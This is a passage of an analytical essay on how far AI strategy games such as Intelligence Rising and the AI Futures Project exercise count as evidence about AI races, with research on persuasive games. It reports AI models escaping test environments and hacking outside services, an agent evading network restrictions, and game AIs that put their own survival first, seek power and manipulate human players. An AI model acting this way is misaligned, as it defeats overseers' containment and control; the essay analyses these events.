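Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that the real world is prone to racing. A heavily steered game ends in racing 95% of the time if the world is like that, and 90% of the time if it isn't. In 100 games for each kind of world, players would race 95 times in the race-prone world and 90 times in the other. Of those 185 races, 95, or 51%, would happen in the race-prone world. So after watching players race, this person should move from 50% to 51%.

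If the figures are 80% and 30%, there are 110 races and 80 of them happen in the race-prone world, so the same person should now move to 73%. Each race is much better evidence in this game, although the game produces fewer of them.

| Chance of racing if the world is prone to it | Chance if it is not | Belief after a race | Belief after a game without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Cannot happen |
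| 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two chances. Starting from 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, a ratio of 95 to 90 barely changes the odds, while a ratio of 80 to 30 makes them 8 to 3. The critic's conclusion is exactly right only in the top row, where the rules stipulate the race and the ratio is 1.

In a heavily steered game, a session without a race is much more informative than one with a race, because it lowers the belief from 50% to 33%. Designers who want to learn about the world should therefore focus on the sessions that ended differently from how the rules steered them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues are somewhat optimistic because players coordinated in "a handful of games", but without a full tally, nobody can say how rare those games were.

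Nobody knows how likely a given outcome is in any of these games if the designers' beliefs are true, or how likely it is if they are false. The rulebook and dice would be the same in both cases, so the two probabilities can differ only because of the players, who may know something about how companies and governments behave. If they know nothing about this, then however much freedom they had in the game, the probabilities are equal and the outcome provides no evidence for or against the beliefs.

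This makes the choice of players very important. At least 39 of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising included some people who worked on AI or were training to, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues say makes the play more realistic. That is probably true for questions about what AI can do. But a researcher who studies AI governance knows about the pressures on a chief executive mostly from reading, and may have read the same sources as the designers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that experts in international relations would expect many of the patterns in their games. Those patterns may have appeared because the games are accurate, or because everyone at the table already knew the theory.

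### Why repeating the game does not help

All 43 games used the same rules, so a mistake in the rules would affect every session, and the games aren't independent tests of the designers' belief. If they were independent, with a 95% chance of a race if the belief is true and a 90% chance if it is false, 43 races in a row would raise confidence in the belief from 50% to 91%. Playing more games gives a more precise estimate of how often these rules produce racing among similar players, but it doesn't show whether the rules are right.

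A long run of races can weaken the case that the world is prone to racing. Suppose the game is equally likely to be informative or rigged. In an informative game, players race 80% of the time if the world is prone to racing and 30% of the time if it isn't. In a rigged game, they race 95% of the time in any world. A 50% belief that the world is prone to racing rises to 58% after one race and 61% after two. After ten races in a row it has fallen to 54%, and after 43 it is back to about 50%.

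Even in a race-prone world, an informative game would sometimes end without a race, so a longer unbroken run of races makes rigging a better explanation. By the tenth race in a row, the chance that the game is rigged has risen from 50% to 92%. A designer who reports that players *always* race therefore gives a sceptic a reason to examine the rules.

These figures are invented, and actual sessions of Intelligence Rising did not all end the same way. The same reasoning applies across different games, though less strictly. Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's exercise have different designers and rules, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than another session of either. It is still weaker evidence than it seems, because both teams started with similar worries and invited similar people.

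### What defenders of the games can say

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the range of actions in Intelligence Rising as "broad" and "unbounded". One team playing as Tencent, for instance, recruited researchers through the company's popular video games. Someone defending the game's outcome as evidence can argue that if players with that much freedom still race, the race must come from their choices and not from the game's design.

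The critic answers that players choose only their actions. The facilitator decides what happens as a result, and the victory conditions determine which results count as success. Players are also limited to the technology tree, which the designers wrote in advance. A player who thinks that making AI safe will turn out to be easy cannot discover this during play.

Another defence is that designers may include a rule because it is accurate. Flight simulators include gravity for this reason, and people don't regard a simulated crash as propaganda. If companies really do move faster than governments, a game in which they didn't would be misleading.

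Playing an AI game adds no evidence for the beliefs built into its rules. Engineers trust a flight simulator because they have compared it with real aircraft. The evidence for a rule in an AI game is whatever persuaded the designer to include it, such as how slowly car regulation developed, and a sceptic should examine that history directly. The pace of technology in Intelligence Rising held up well when the designers compared it with real events, but that evidence also came from outside the game.

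The best defence is that people can learn from a model what follows from things they already accept. A mathematical proof contains nothing that wasn't in its premises, but people still learn from it because they can't see all the consequences of those premises at once. Similarly, someone might accept the odds of the safety roll for a single team and still be surprised by how fast they worsen when several teams deploy.

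This is a real benefit, but it supports the conclusion only if the premises are true. Jake Sullivan, who thinks that safety helps a country win, would reject an early premise, so he could reject the conclusion too. The defence also covers only the parts of a game that a designer could have worked out on paper. A player's decision to break a treaty isn't deduced from the premises, so we still have to ask what that player knew about treaties.

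A game without racing would be just as rhetorical as one with it, because no set of rules is neutral. If a designer left out rivalry and let every company take as long as it liked, the rules would imply that competitive pressure doesn't matter.

A consistent critic should agree, and add that the peaceful game couldn't support its designer's beliefs either. But the reply does show that a critic is inconsistent if they treat racing in a game as an assumption and cooperation as common sense. It also suggests that results are more worth having when they contradict the designer's expectations. If David Sacks wrote a game in which he expected careful companies to be safe and prosperous, and his players raced to disaster anyway, nobody could say that he had designed the game to end that way.

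### What real companies have done

The behaviour of real companies is a better test of the race story than a game's outcome, because it doesn't depend on a designer's rules. But this evidence is also limited, since there are only a few leading companies and they choose what to disclose.

OpenAI and Anthropic are certainly still competing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, judged them "neck and neck" in a November 2026 comparison that gave their best models the same score and put their spending commitments on computing at $750 billion and $895 billion. Both have stronger models that they haven't released. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic had three, dating from August, September and November, and the last was well ahead of anything it had made public.

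However, companies can compete without racing, meaning going faster than is safe. Airlines compete fiercely and still have very few crashes. An incident in July 2026 is better evidence for the race story. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. The models had evidently become too capable for OpenAI's containment. It is harder to say whether rivalry caused this, because a company with no competitors could also have misjudged how well its tests were sealed.

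OpenAI's next actions fit the race story less well. The company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to take the time its safety standards required. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. TechSpot reported that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. The company also added monitoring that raised the computing cost of the work it covered by about 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

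A second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an AI agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models and decided never to restart the run involved. The pause lasted until 1 October.

According to the race story, a rival will use such a pause to pull ahead. The evidence on Anthropic is mixed too. The Next Web reported that Anthropic said in August that it didn't need to slow down. But 千龙网 reported that Anthropic later paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, after it found that its own models had escaped from tests.

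A sceptic could also attribute OpenAI's caution to self-interest. Its models had just hacked five outside services, and the company needed to reassure people. It was also short of computing power, and a company in that position gives up less by halting a training run. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

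### Why a training pause is a different choice

OpenAI and the players of Intelligence Rising were making different decisions. OpenAI's pauses therefore don't show that real companies are more careful than players, even though no team in the game delayed deployment over imminent safety concerns.

The players were deciding whether to deploy a finished system, the most advanced in the game. They were usually close to their last turn, and had only a facilitator's warning that something might go wrong. OpenAI, by contrast, stopped training unfinished models after something had already gone wrong. ChatGPT stayed available throughout, and the company could pause and carry on competing the following month.

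The length of the delay matters too. A round of Intelligence Rising covers two years, so a team that waits for the next round delays about fifty times as long as OpenAI did in August. Players could not stop for two weeks, fix a fault and continue. Some might well have done so if the rules had allowed it.

The closest parallel in the game to OpenAI's August pause is the pause that teams sometimes took together before anyone reached AGI. But OpenAI paused alone, which is modest evidence against the strongest version of the race story, in which no company can risk slowing down by itself. It is little evidence about whether a company would hold back a system that could win it the whole race.

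A closer match would be a company that finished a very powerful model and declined to release it for safety reasons. The unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI might turn out to be examples, but for now an outsider can't easily tell whether a company is withholding a model or still testing it. A company can also use an unreleased model for its own research, so withholding it may not slow anything down.

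### Talk of a race and talk of limits

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh were early critics of describing AI development as a race. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite their 2018 work for the point that powerful actors will be tempted to perceive AI as a race and to neglect the dangers they share. If perceptions can have this effect, a game could help cause the race it warns against. An official who loses to China in the game may return to work determined not to lose in reality, and the resulting race would then seem to confirm the game. That evidence would also be circular, because the game would have helped produce it through its effect on players rather than through its rules.

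This can happen without designers intending it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that *AI 2027* is "not a recommendation or exhortation", which fairly describes their purpose, but they can't control what readers do. A warning can also frighten people into cooperating, as most of these designers hope it will.

In the autumn of 2026, leading companies started to talk publicly about limits. Sam Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals at an OpenAI staff meeting in September, according to Siddiqui. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he then backed "pacing" in public and accepted that it would have a downside. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he has also said pacing doesn't mean an end to innovation.

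In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring the pace by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before later training. Each company would promise not to pass an agreed level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pachocki began by publishing OpenAI's own figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which he admits that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

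Within two weeks, Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan (2026), published the company's own figures in return in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. He also warned that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could game it, and that a limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much such a limit could achieve. Among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models overall. Ivanov doubts we can assume the same is true of the leading companies' models, but if it is, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

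This exchange counts somewhat against a pattern that Gruetzemacher and colleagues found in Intelligence Rising, where cooperation usually came only from the top down, through nationalisation or a partnership with government. Here, two fierce competitors gave each other useful information without a government forcing them to.

But believers in the race story can explain the exchange as well. Companies in the game also praised safety to governments and neglected it in private. It is easy for a company to speak in favour of limits, and OpenAI had done so before. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested that the most advanced projects might need to agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. Even OpenAI's latest proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, argues that competition "drives progress".

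The two views imply different outcomes if a company reaches an agreed limit first while a rival that hasn't signed up is close behind. If the race story is right, the company will find a reason to continue. By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had published their curves but hadn't agreed on a limit that would require either to stop.

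## What is known about how games change players' beliefs

A game can change what its players believe about AI companies even if it is poor evidence about them. Suppose a congressional staffer who has never thought much about AI spends an afternoon playing as an AI company, and a rival's carelessly built system destroys the world. She might become more interested in AI. She might raise her estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 15%. She might accept the game's explanation that companies neglect safety because a careful company would fall behind. Or she might start to support a treaty that slows AI down.

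These changes can happen separately. A player could become much more worried about AI but attribute the danger to badly written software. She could also accept that companies are racing and conclude, as David Sacks would, that the United States needs to win.

Critics of procedural rhetoric mainly fear that players will pick up a claim about competition from a game's scoring rules without noticing that a designer chose them. Players' growing interest in AI is not evidence of this, and a higher estimate of risk could come from an afternoon of talking about disaster, whatever the rules. To show that the rules persuaded players, a researcher would have to change one, for example so that skipping safety no longer helps a company win, and find that players of the new version leave with different beliefs about competition. Most experiments instead compare a game with a text, a video, an unrelated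 game or nothing, so they are better at showing whether a game persuades people than why.

### Playing, watching and reading

In Darfur Is Dying, the player is a child in a refugee camp who has to fetch water while militiamen patrol in jeeps. Peng, Lee and Heeter published two experiments on the game in 2010. People who played it reported greater willingness to help than people who read a text telling the same story. In the second experiment, players also reported greater willingness than people who only watched the game.

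Steinemann, Mekler and Opwis partly repeated this design with 234 people in *Increasing Donating Behavior Through a Game for Change* (2015). They presented the story as plain text, as text with pictures and as the game itself, each in an interactive and a non-interactive version. Afterwards everyone received an unexpected dollar and could give any share of it to a charity for Darfur. People who had an interactive version gave 63% on average, and the others gave 51%.

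The difference was about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers ordinarily vary), which researchers usually call a small effect. But unlike in Peng, Lee and Heeter's study, the interactive versions did not make people *say* they were more willing to help.

Readers of the interactive text chose which way the child should run, but unless they ran straight at a jeep, the story continued in the same way and the militia caught her on the eighth page. They didn't know that the capture was fixed in advance. They gave 65% of their dollar, compared with 49% for readers of the plain text and 67% for people who played the game. The groups were small, so these figures are rough, but making choices that didn't change the story seems to have raised donations about as much as playing did.

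Other researchers have found no advantage in playing. *Investigating the Effects of a Persuasive Digital Game* (van 't Riet, Meeuwes and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with Against All Odds, a game about fleeing a dictatorship. In the first, 131 students each played the game, watched part of a television programme about refugees, read a newspaper interview with two refugees, or did none of these. In the second, 94 students each played the game, read a description of its events, or did neither. Willingness to help refugees was similar in every group, and the texts absorbed people more than the game did.

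In the third experiment, 161 school pupils either played the game or watched a recording of it. Willingness to help fell from 4.6 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale among the players and barely changed among the watchers. Van ’t Riet and colleagues suggest that working out which button to press may have distracted players from the message. They don't conclude that the game backfired, since players in the first two experiments did no worse than people who saw nothing. Those two experiments could easily have missed a modest benefit, though, because experiments with groups of about thirty can reliably detect only effects of around 0.7 standard deviations or more.

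### When players learn a different lesson

An advertising agency designed the game SPENT to build empathy for poor people. The player is an unemployed single parent with $1,000 who has to get through a month, choosing, for example, between repairing the car and risking being fired for arriving late by bus. In *Playing below the poverty line* (Roussos and Dovidio, 2016), 227 people played SPENT, watched somebody else play it, or played an unrelated game about natural disasters. Watching made people warmer toward the poor and more supportive of government help, but playing had no significant effect on attitudes.

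Roussos and Dovidio had suspected that playing might do harm, because a game gives players decisions to make and so may lead them to think that poor people could escape poverty by deciding better. In the first experiment, players felt more in control of events than watchers but were no more likely to think poverty controllable. In a second experiment, people who began with little faith that society rewards merit had less positive attitudes toward the poor after playing SPENT, because playing had strengthened their belief that people can control whether they are poor.

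This is a change in beliefs about causes, which is the kind of change that the worry about procedural rhetoric is about, but it is not the change the designers wanted. An AI game could misfire in the same way. A player who saves the world with a clever treaty in the last half-hour might conclude that AI will be safe as long as sensible people are in charge.

Greater support for a policy also doesn't always lead to more action. *Experiencing poverty in an online simulation* reports that people who played SPENT supported anti-poverty policies more than a comparison group but were less likely to sign a petition.

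The rules may contribute little to the effect of some of the more successful games. People who spent 30 minutes playing a Syrian refugee in *A Path Out* ended up less prejudiced against Syrian refugees than people who had played a mechanically similar game on another subject. The refugee's story, rather than the mechanics, probably explains the difference.

The role a player takes can also affect their beliefs. In the *PeaceMaker* experiment, 69 people played either the Israeli prime minister or the Palestinian president, and those who played the president became more positive about Palestinians. Someone who plays the Chinese government in an AI game might likewise come to see China's point of view, whatever the game's rules imply about AI races.

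### How large the effects are and how long they last

*Video Games and Attitude Change* (Kolek, Ropovik and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of many experiments on video games that tell a story. The average effect on players' stated attitudes was 0.24 standard deviations, which puts the average player past about 59% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the games had no effect. On indirect tests of attitude, the effect was 0.36 standard deviations. Kolek and colleagues judged half of the experiments to be at high risk of bias but saw little sign that researchers had left failed experiments unpublished.

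A small average effect is consistent with the mixed results for individual games. But it is a poor guide to AI strategy games, where players talk to one another for hours and an expert tells them what happens. Those features could make the effect larger, or give players more chances to argue with the message.

In *Seeing the World Through the Other's Eye*, Simonovits, Kezdi and Kardos randomly assigned young Hungarians to play either an online game about the lives of Roma people or an unrelated game. The Roma game reduced prejudice by an amount equal to half the gap between far-right and centre-right voters, and it cut the share of players intending to vote for the far right by ten percentage points. The effects lasted at least a month, according to the abstract.

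A Czech experiment suggests that a game's effect on specific attitudes lasts longer than its effect on general ones. Kolek, Šisler and other researchers tested a game about Czechoslovakia's expulsion of its Sudeten Germans after the Second World War. University XP's *Can video games change attitudes towards history* quotes their results. Compared with a control group, players became more critical of specific aspects of the expulsion (by 0.53 standard deviations) and of the expulsion in general (by 0.34). At a later follow-up, the specific effect was still 0.44, but the general effect had shrunk to 0.16 and was no longer statistically significant. If AI games work similarly, a player might lose a general sense of alarm within months but still believe that companies hide their research from treaty inspectors.

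It can be hard to establish even whether a game's effect grows or fades over time. Ruggiero compared SPENT with an article about homelessness and measured the effects again three weeks later. Steinemann and colleagues say the effect Ruggiero found for the game had weakened by then, though less than in the other groups, whereas van 't Riet and colleagues say it became significant only at the follow-up.

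### World Climate

World Climate resembles the AI games more closely than any of these video games do. People concerned about climate change designed it, the players act as governments, and a facilitator runs each session, which lasts one and a half to three hours. More than 42,000 people in 77 countries played it between August 2015 and May 2018.

Players join one of six delegations, such as China or the European Union. The facilitator, playing a senior UN official, gives a talk on climate change and its dangers. The delegations then negotiate, make speeches and pledge emissions cuts. The facilitator enters the pledges into C-ROADS, a computer model of the climate, which shows the resulting temperature within about a second. In the organisers' experience, the first pledges always miss the target of well below 2°C of warming, and often lead to about 3.3°C. The facilitator shows maps of flooded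 coastal cities, the delegations try again, and everyone discusses the session at the end.

In *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018) surveyed players before and after 39 sessions in eight countries. Of the 2,042 participants, 42% returned surveys complete enough to use. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

| What the survey measured | Before | After | Effect (standard deviations) |
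|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that humans cause climate change | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Understanding how carbon dioxide builds up | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Sense of urgency | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Hope | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intention to act | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

Most players also said they wanted to learn more, from 73% for climate science to 87% for solutions. So World Climate seems to modestly affect players' interest in climate change, their sense of its danger and their beliefs about its causes. The survey measured willingness to take political action but not support for a particular policy.

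The second row comes closest to procedural rhetoric. Players often pledge a small cut in emissions, expect the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to fall, and then see it rise on the screen. When they ask why, the facilitator explains that carbon dioxide accumulates like water in a bath whose tap runs faster than its drain. A third of the players answered the survey's question on this correctly before the session, and half did afterwards.

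But players don't seem to have been motivated by what they learned about causes. Those who came to feel more urgency or hope also tended to become more willing to act, while gains in knowledge were not significantly associated with willingness once Rooney-Varga and colleagues controlled for the emotional changes. The study measured understanding crudely, with a single right-or-wrong question, so it could have missed a weak link. Still, an AI game might make officials eager to act without convincing them of its theory of racing.

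Among Americans who opposed government regulation of markets, the share who knew that humans cause climate change rose from 65% to about 82%, an encouraging result for the designers. Among those who favoured regulation, it rose from 86% to 91%. Opponents' sense of urgency rose by 0.50 standard deviations according to the paper's table, or 0.62 according to its text, both above the average for all players.

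Rooney-Varga and colleagues report that the two groups no longer differed significantly in knowledge, urgency or intention after playing. This result depends on a very strict significance threshold, which they adopted because they ran 104 tests. By the usual threshold, opponents of regulation still felt less urgency. These opponents were also fairly mild sceptics, since most of them accepted the human role in climate change before playing.

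### What a control group would have added

Nobody surveyed similar people who did not play, so the evaluation can't separate the game's effect from other influences. The facilitator's talk covers the causes and dangers of climate change, and players might have learned as much from that talk alone. The first survey may also have prompted them to think about the subject. They could guess what answers the organisers hoped for, particularly as some of the evaluators ran sessions. Rooney-Varga and colleagues cite research showing that lectures on climate change have little effect, and propose a direct comparison as future work.

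A control group would also help interpret the difference between players who started with low and high urgency. Those in the lowest third rose from 0.59 to 0.69, an effect size of 0.86, while those in the top third slipped from 0.88 to 0.87. Rooney-Varga and colleagues take this to mean that the game works best on people who start out unconcerned. But people who score unusually low or high on one survey tend to score nearer the average on the next, even if nothing happens in between. This tendency probably accounts for some of the large effect. It can't explain the rise in the average for all players, or much of the rise among opponents of regulation, whom the researchers identified with a different question.

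About 44% of the participants had to play as part of a course unrelated to climate change, and their gains were similar to the volunteers', which reduces the concern about self-selection. Players answered the second survey within a few days, so we don't know how long the changes last. Nobody checked whether players went on to do what they intended.

An AI safety group that copied World Climate would also lack a simulator like C-ROADS, which closely reproduces climate records since 1850. Players can change disputed settings in C-ROADS, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. No comparable record exists of companies approaching AGI, so an equally persuasive AI game would rest on much less evidence.

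### What players of AI games report

The published evidence on AI games consists mostly of impressions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe that Intelligence Rising has effectively exposed participants to the complexities and uncertainties of governing AI, but exposure doesn't establish what participants believed afterwards. The three facilitators write more about changes in themselves, such as feeling the uncertainty and the fast pace of progress more viscerally. They had run the game for years while real AI advanced quickly, so they can't easily tell whether the game or the real advances affected them.

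Their paper also lists a separate, forthcoming evaluation of the game's effect on participants, by Lara Mani and others. Mani helped design the online version, so the evaluators would not be complete outsiders, though this is also true of the people who evaluated World Climate.

Steven Adler, an AI researcher, has described playing the AI in the AI Futures Project's exercise. About a dozen people took part, one of them representing the entire AI safety movement. Adler began by rolling dice to determine the AI's values. The roll went badly, and his character had to put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity, though it wasn't evil. He says this gave him an interesting perspective on trying to succeed as a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what people want.

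His account helps readers understand how the exercise feels, but it can't show that the exercise persuades people. Adler already believed that nobody knows how to make AI systems behave as we want. His character chose self-preservation because of a dice roll, so its disloyalty taught him nothing about whether real AI would be disloyal. He might still have learned how easily a disloyal AI could succeed, although the game's outcome depended partly on how the other players and the facilitator responded. Adler points out that a real superintelligence would probably make better plans than his.

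Surveys of willing players can produce high numbers but still be weak evidence that a game changed anyone's beliefs. The human rights group Breakthrough ran an online game set in a future America. Its *America 2049 Evaluation* (2011) reports that 89 of the 104 players who completed a follow-up survey (86%) were at least somewhat willing to become active on an issue from the game. Players who disliked the game had little reason to complete the survey, and many of those who liked it may already have been activists. AI games have the same problem because many of their players come from the AI field.

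A proper test is possible but slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.24 standard deviations, a researcher would need about 270 players and as many people in a comparison group. At ten players a session, that means 27 sessions, or more than two years at the pace of Intelligence Rising. The study would actually need more players than this, because players in the same session influence one another, so their answers aren't fully independent. The researcher should ask separately about the chance of catastrophe, its causes and particular policies, and repeat the questions some months later.

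### Resistance and the debrief

Players don't accept everything a game shows them. For example, one player of the AI Futures Project's game doubted the competence of its American government. *Video Games as Change Agents* (Lavender, 2011) compared a game about homelessness with a short story and a control group. The results were mixed, but the paper concluded that games can reinforce an activist's message, especially if players find them realistic. AI researchers are well placed to judge how realistically a game portrays AI, but they may be no better than anyone else at judging its portrayal of the Chinese government.

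Frightening messages often provoke denial. Rooney-Varga and colleagues guess that World Climate meets so little resistance because players' fear comes from watching the results of their own decisions, and because they hear most of the arguments from one another. If the researchers are right, a misleading game would be more dangerous for the same reason. The staffer would be on her guard against a lecture about racing, but she might trust a conclusion she seemed to have reached herself.

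A debrief that explains the rules could therefore weaken persuasion, because players would see how much of their discovery the designer had arranged. It could also strengthen persuasion if players come to trust a designer who is open with them, or find that the argument still holds once they can see all of it. The World Climate evaluation can't show which effect occurs, because every session ended with a debrief and players answered the second survey afterwards. Steinemann and colleagues could have tested this by telling half the readers of the interactive text, before they chose a donation, that the child would have been caught anyway.

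Intelligence Rising allows an even simpler test. Its debriefs discuss the game's deliberately fast pace, so a facilitator could ask players, just before and just after the debrief, when they expect radically transformative AI to arrive. If their estimates move back to later dates, players had been treating the game's pace as a forecast, and the debrief corrected at least some of the error.

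## What happened when games and models were re-run with different assumptions

Changing an assumption and replaying a game is a fairly direct way to find out how much the result depends on that assumption. The AI Futures Project has done this with its tabletop exercise. Thomas Kwa, who played in two of the altered sessions, reports that humanity won one easily and lost the other just as easily.

### The AI Futures exercise with two different governments

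The standard exercise starts in April 2027 of the AI 2027 scenario. The AI Futures Project chose that month because it is the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The designers think governments are unlikely to intervene much before then, and that no AI company is likely to become secure enough to keep China out. After that, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves.

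In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes the main rules. Each round takes half an hour and covers a few months. AI becomes more capable on the schedule in AI 2027, which reaches superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Whoever plays the AI rolls dice at the start to determine its values. Adler played the AI, and the roll made it put its own survival first. The other players pursue their characters' goals, and a facilitator from the project guides the story.

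Players can agree to stop AI progress, but the game doesn't allow for progress that is slow on its own. The facilitator decides much of the rest. In a discussion of *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, someone who had played the exercise wanted the game to respond accurately to players' creative strategies, but felt the game master only had time for quick, improvised decisions.

Most runs end with superintelligence, according to the AI Futures Project. Cyberattacks happen in every run, some runs include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated into a world war. The AI follows human intentions in some runs but not in others, which is expected because dice help decide the outcome.

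In Kwa's first session, an unusually worried and competent American government led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won. In the second session, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the unusually worried and competent one, and it considered both an AI catastrophe and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The other human players acted as they expected their characters to act in reality, and the AIs won.

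Kwa attributes the difference to what each country could do if talks failed. The United States could carry on, probably win the race and accept some risk of an AI takeover. China was behind, so it would accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. When China proposed a pause, it had nothing to offer an American government that didn't much fear a takeover. It couldn't even persuade Brazil to support its counterproposal, because Brazil was afraid to oppose the United States.

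This account of the bargaining is plausible, and the result counts somewhat in the designers' favour, because someone using the game only to promote treaties would have preferred a treaty to work no matter who proposed it. The two sessions also show that the rules don't guarantee a catastrophe.

These games can't show that the change of government caused the change of ending, because too much else differed. The American government went from cautious to ordinary while the Chinese government went from ordinary to cautious. Some of the players were presumably different, and some may have negotiated better than others. Daniel Kokotajlo thought the Chinese team could have pushed harder for a deal early on, and wanted to try the scenario again.

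The AI's goals may also have differed between the sessions. In the session that China lost, the AI sought power within some ethical limits, and the American companies missed this because they tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour. Kwa doesn't report what the AI wanted in the session that the humans won. If the dice made the AI friendlier in that session, that could explain part of the humans' victory.

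Luck alone could also produce this pattern. If the humans had an even chance of winning each version, they would win the first and lose the second a quarter of the time.

The starting date also matters. "Optimal China" began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to build computing power or find allies. The session therefore tested a Chinese government that becomes cautious very late. A game that started five years earlier might have ended differently with the same players.

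The winning session also resembled the designers' own policy. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls its Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, "a recommendation, not a prediction". Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't assume the political change the policy needs. He notes that individual authors give Plan A only a 3 to 15% chance of happening, and that their analysis gives a roughly 48% chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

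Friedman's objection applies if someone cites the game to show that a pause is likely. It has less force if the question is whether a pause could work once a cautious government was in power, since any game about that question has to assume such a government. But the humans' easy victory looks much more optimistic than the designers' own estimate of how long the agreement would last.

Kwa also wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the AIs in both sessions seem to have been. Once the AIs were capable enough, everyone important needed one as an adviser, and the AIs used conflicts between humans to get what they wanted. Playing "Optimal China" again with less persuasive AIs would help show whether China lost because it had a weak bargaining position or because the AIs were so good at manipulating people.

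### Animal advocates rewrite the exercise

Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, first ran the AI Futures game unchanged to learn the mechanics. It then wrote a scenario about farm animals, tried it at a conference, and revised it for 19 leaders of the animal movement who met in Warsaw in September 2025.

The Warsaw session kept the assigned roles, the rounds of negotiation and the rapid progress of AI, and ran for four rounds over three hours. The new scenario opened in January 2029 under an American administration led by Vance. China was introducing, at home and in parts of Africa, an AI system for managing caged chickens called "Golden Wing". The roles now included meat companies, makers of alternative proteins, animal advocates, their funders and the media, alongside governments and AI companies.

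The American team banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, in the first round. Advocates campaigned against Golden Wing in several African regions, but consumers cared more about cheap and available chicken. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked until American labs built AGI after the second round. The government then ordered the company to fire the strikers, whom it could now replace. By the last turn, a brief agreement to pause AI had collapsed and the world seemed close to war.

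The lessons changed along with the designers' concerns. Sentient Futures concluded that advocates should build relationships with AI companies, prepare for sudden donations from newly rich AI employees, and learn to talk about food security. It also worried that governments could freeze the charitable status of animal groups. A hostile AI, the main danger in the original game, plays no part in its account of what happened.

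The two games had much the same mechanics, and AI progress was just as inexorable in Warsaw, but the players there treated AI as something that made companies and governments more powerful. This difference suggests that players mostly deal with the problems a scenario gives them, so a game about one danger is poor evidence that this danger matters more than others. The Warsaw result doesn't show that hostile AI is unlikely.

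Sentient Futures reports that all runs of its adaptation still moved toward war between the United States and China, and one participant found it striking that both animal versions ended this way. But the adaptation kept the original's rivalry and fast pace of AI, so the repeated ending doesn't independently confirm the original. Two members of the AI Futures Project also helped develop the adaptation. A better check would have kept the chickens but removed the race, for example by starting with a working agreement between the two countries.

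If Sentient Futures ran the game again, it would force more of the players' actions to concern animals, because too many had gone into the AI race. That would probably make the session more useful to animal advocates, but it would also hide the tendency toward war without explaining it.

The most interesting results were unwelcome to the participants. Campaigners found that campaigning didn't work in the game, though the game may have been unfair to them. One participant said that ordinary campaigns lacked the time to play out, and another called the animal organisations "woefully underprepared". Even a good campaign can't do well in four rounds of fast-moving crisis if it needs ten years of steady pressure.

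The ban on cultivated meat shows how much one player can affect a game and the lessons drawn from it. Sentient Futures says the ban had a devastating effect and removed a powerful way to change the food system. If another player in the American team had talked the president out of it, the write-up might have recommended that advocates fund cultivated meat. Sentient Futures sensibly presents its lessons as a starting point for discussion, not as predictions.

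### The Limits to Growth and its critics

A computer model has no players to replace and often no randomness, so a critic can change one assumption and keep everything else the same. The most famous dispute over such a change followed the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972), in which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) simulated the world from 1900 to 2100.

The Club of Rome was an international group of business people, academics and civil servants worried about the future of humanity. Like the designers of many AI games, it wanted to understand a problem and alert the world to it. *Major Global Modeling Studies*, a 1982 chapter by the US Office of Technology Assessment, quotes a critic as saying that the Club "hit on the idea of using a computer to advertise their cause".

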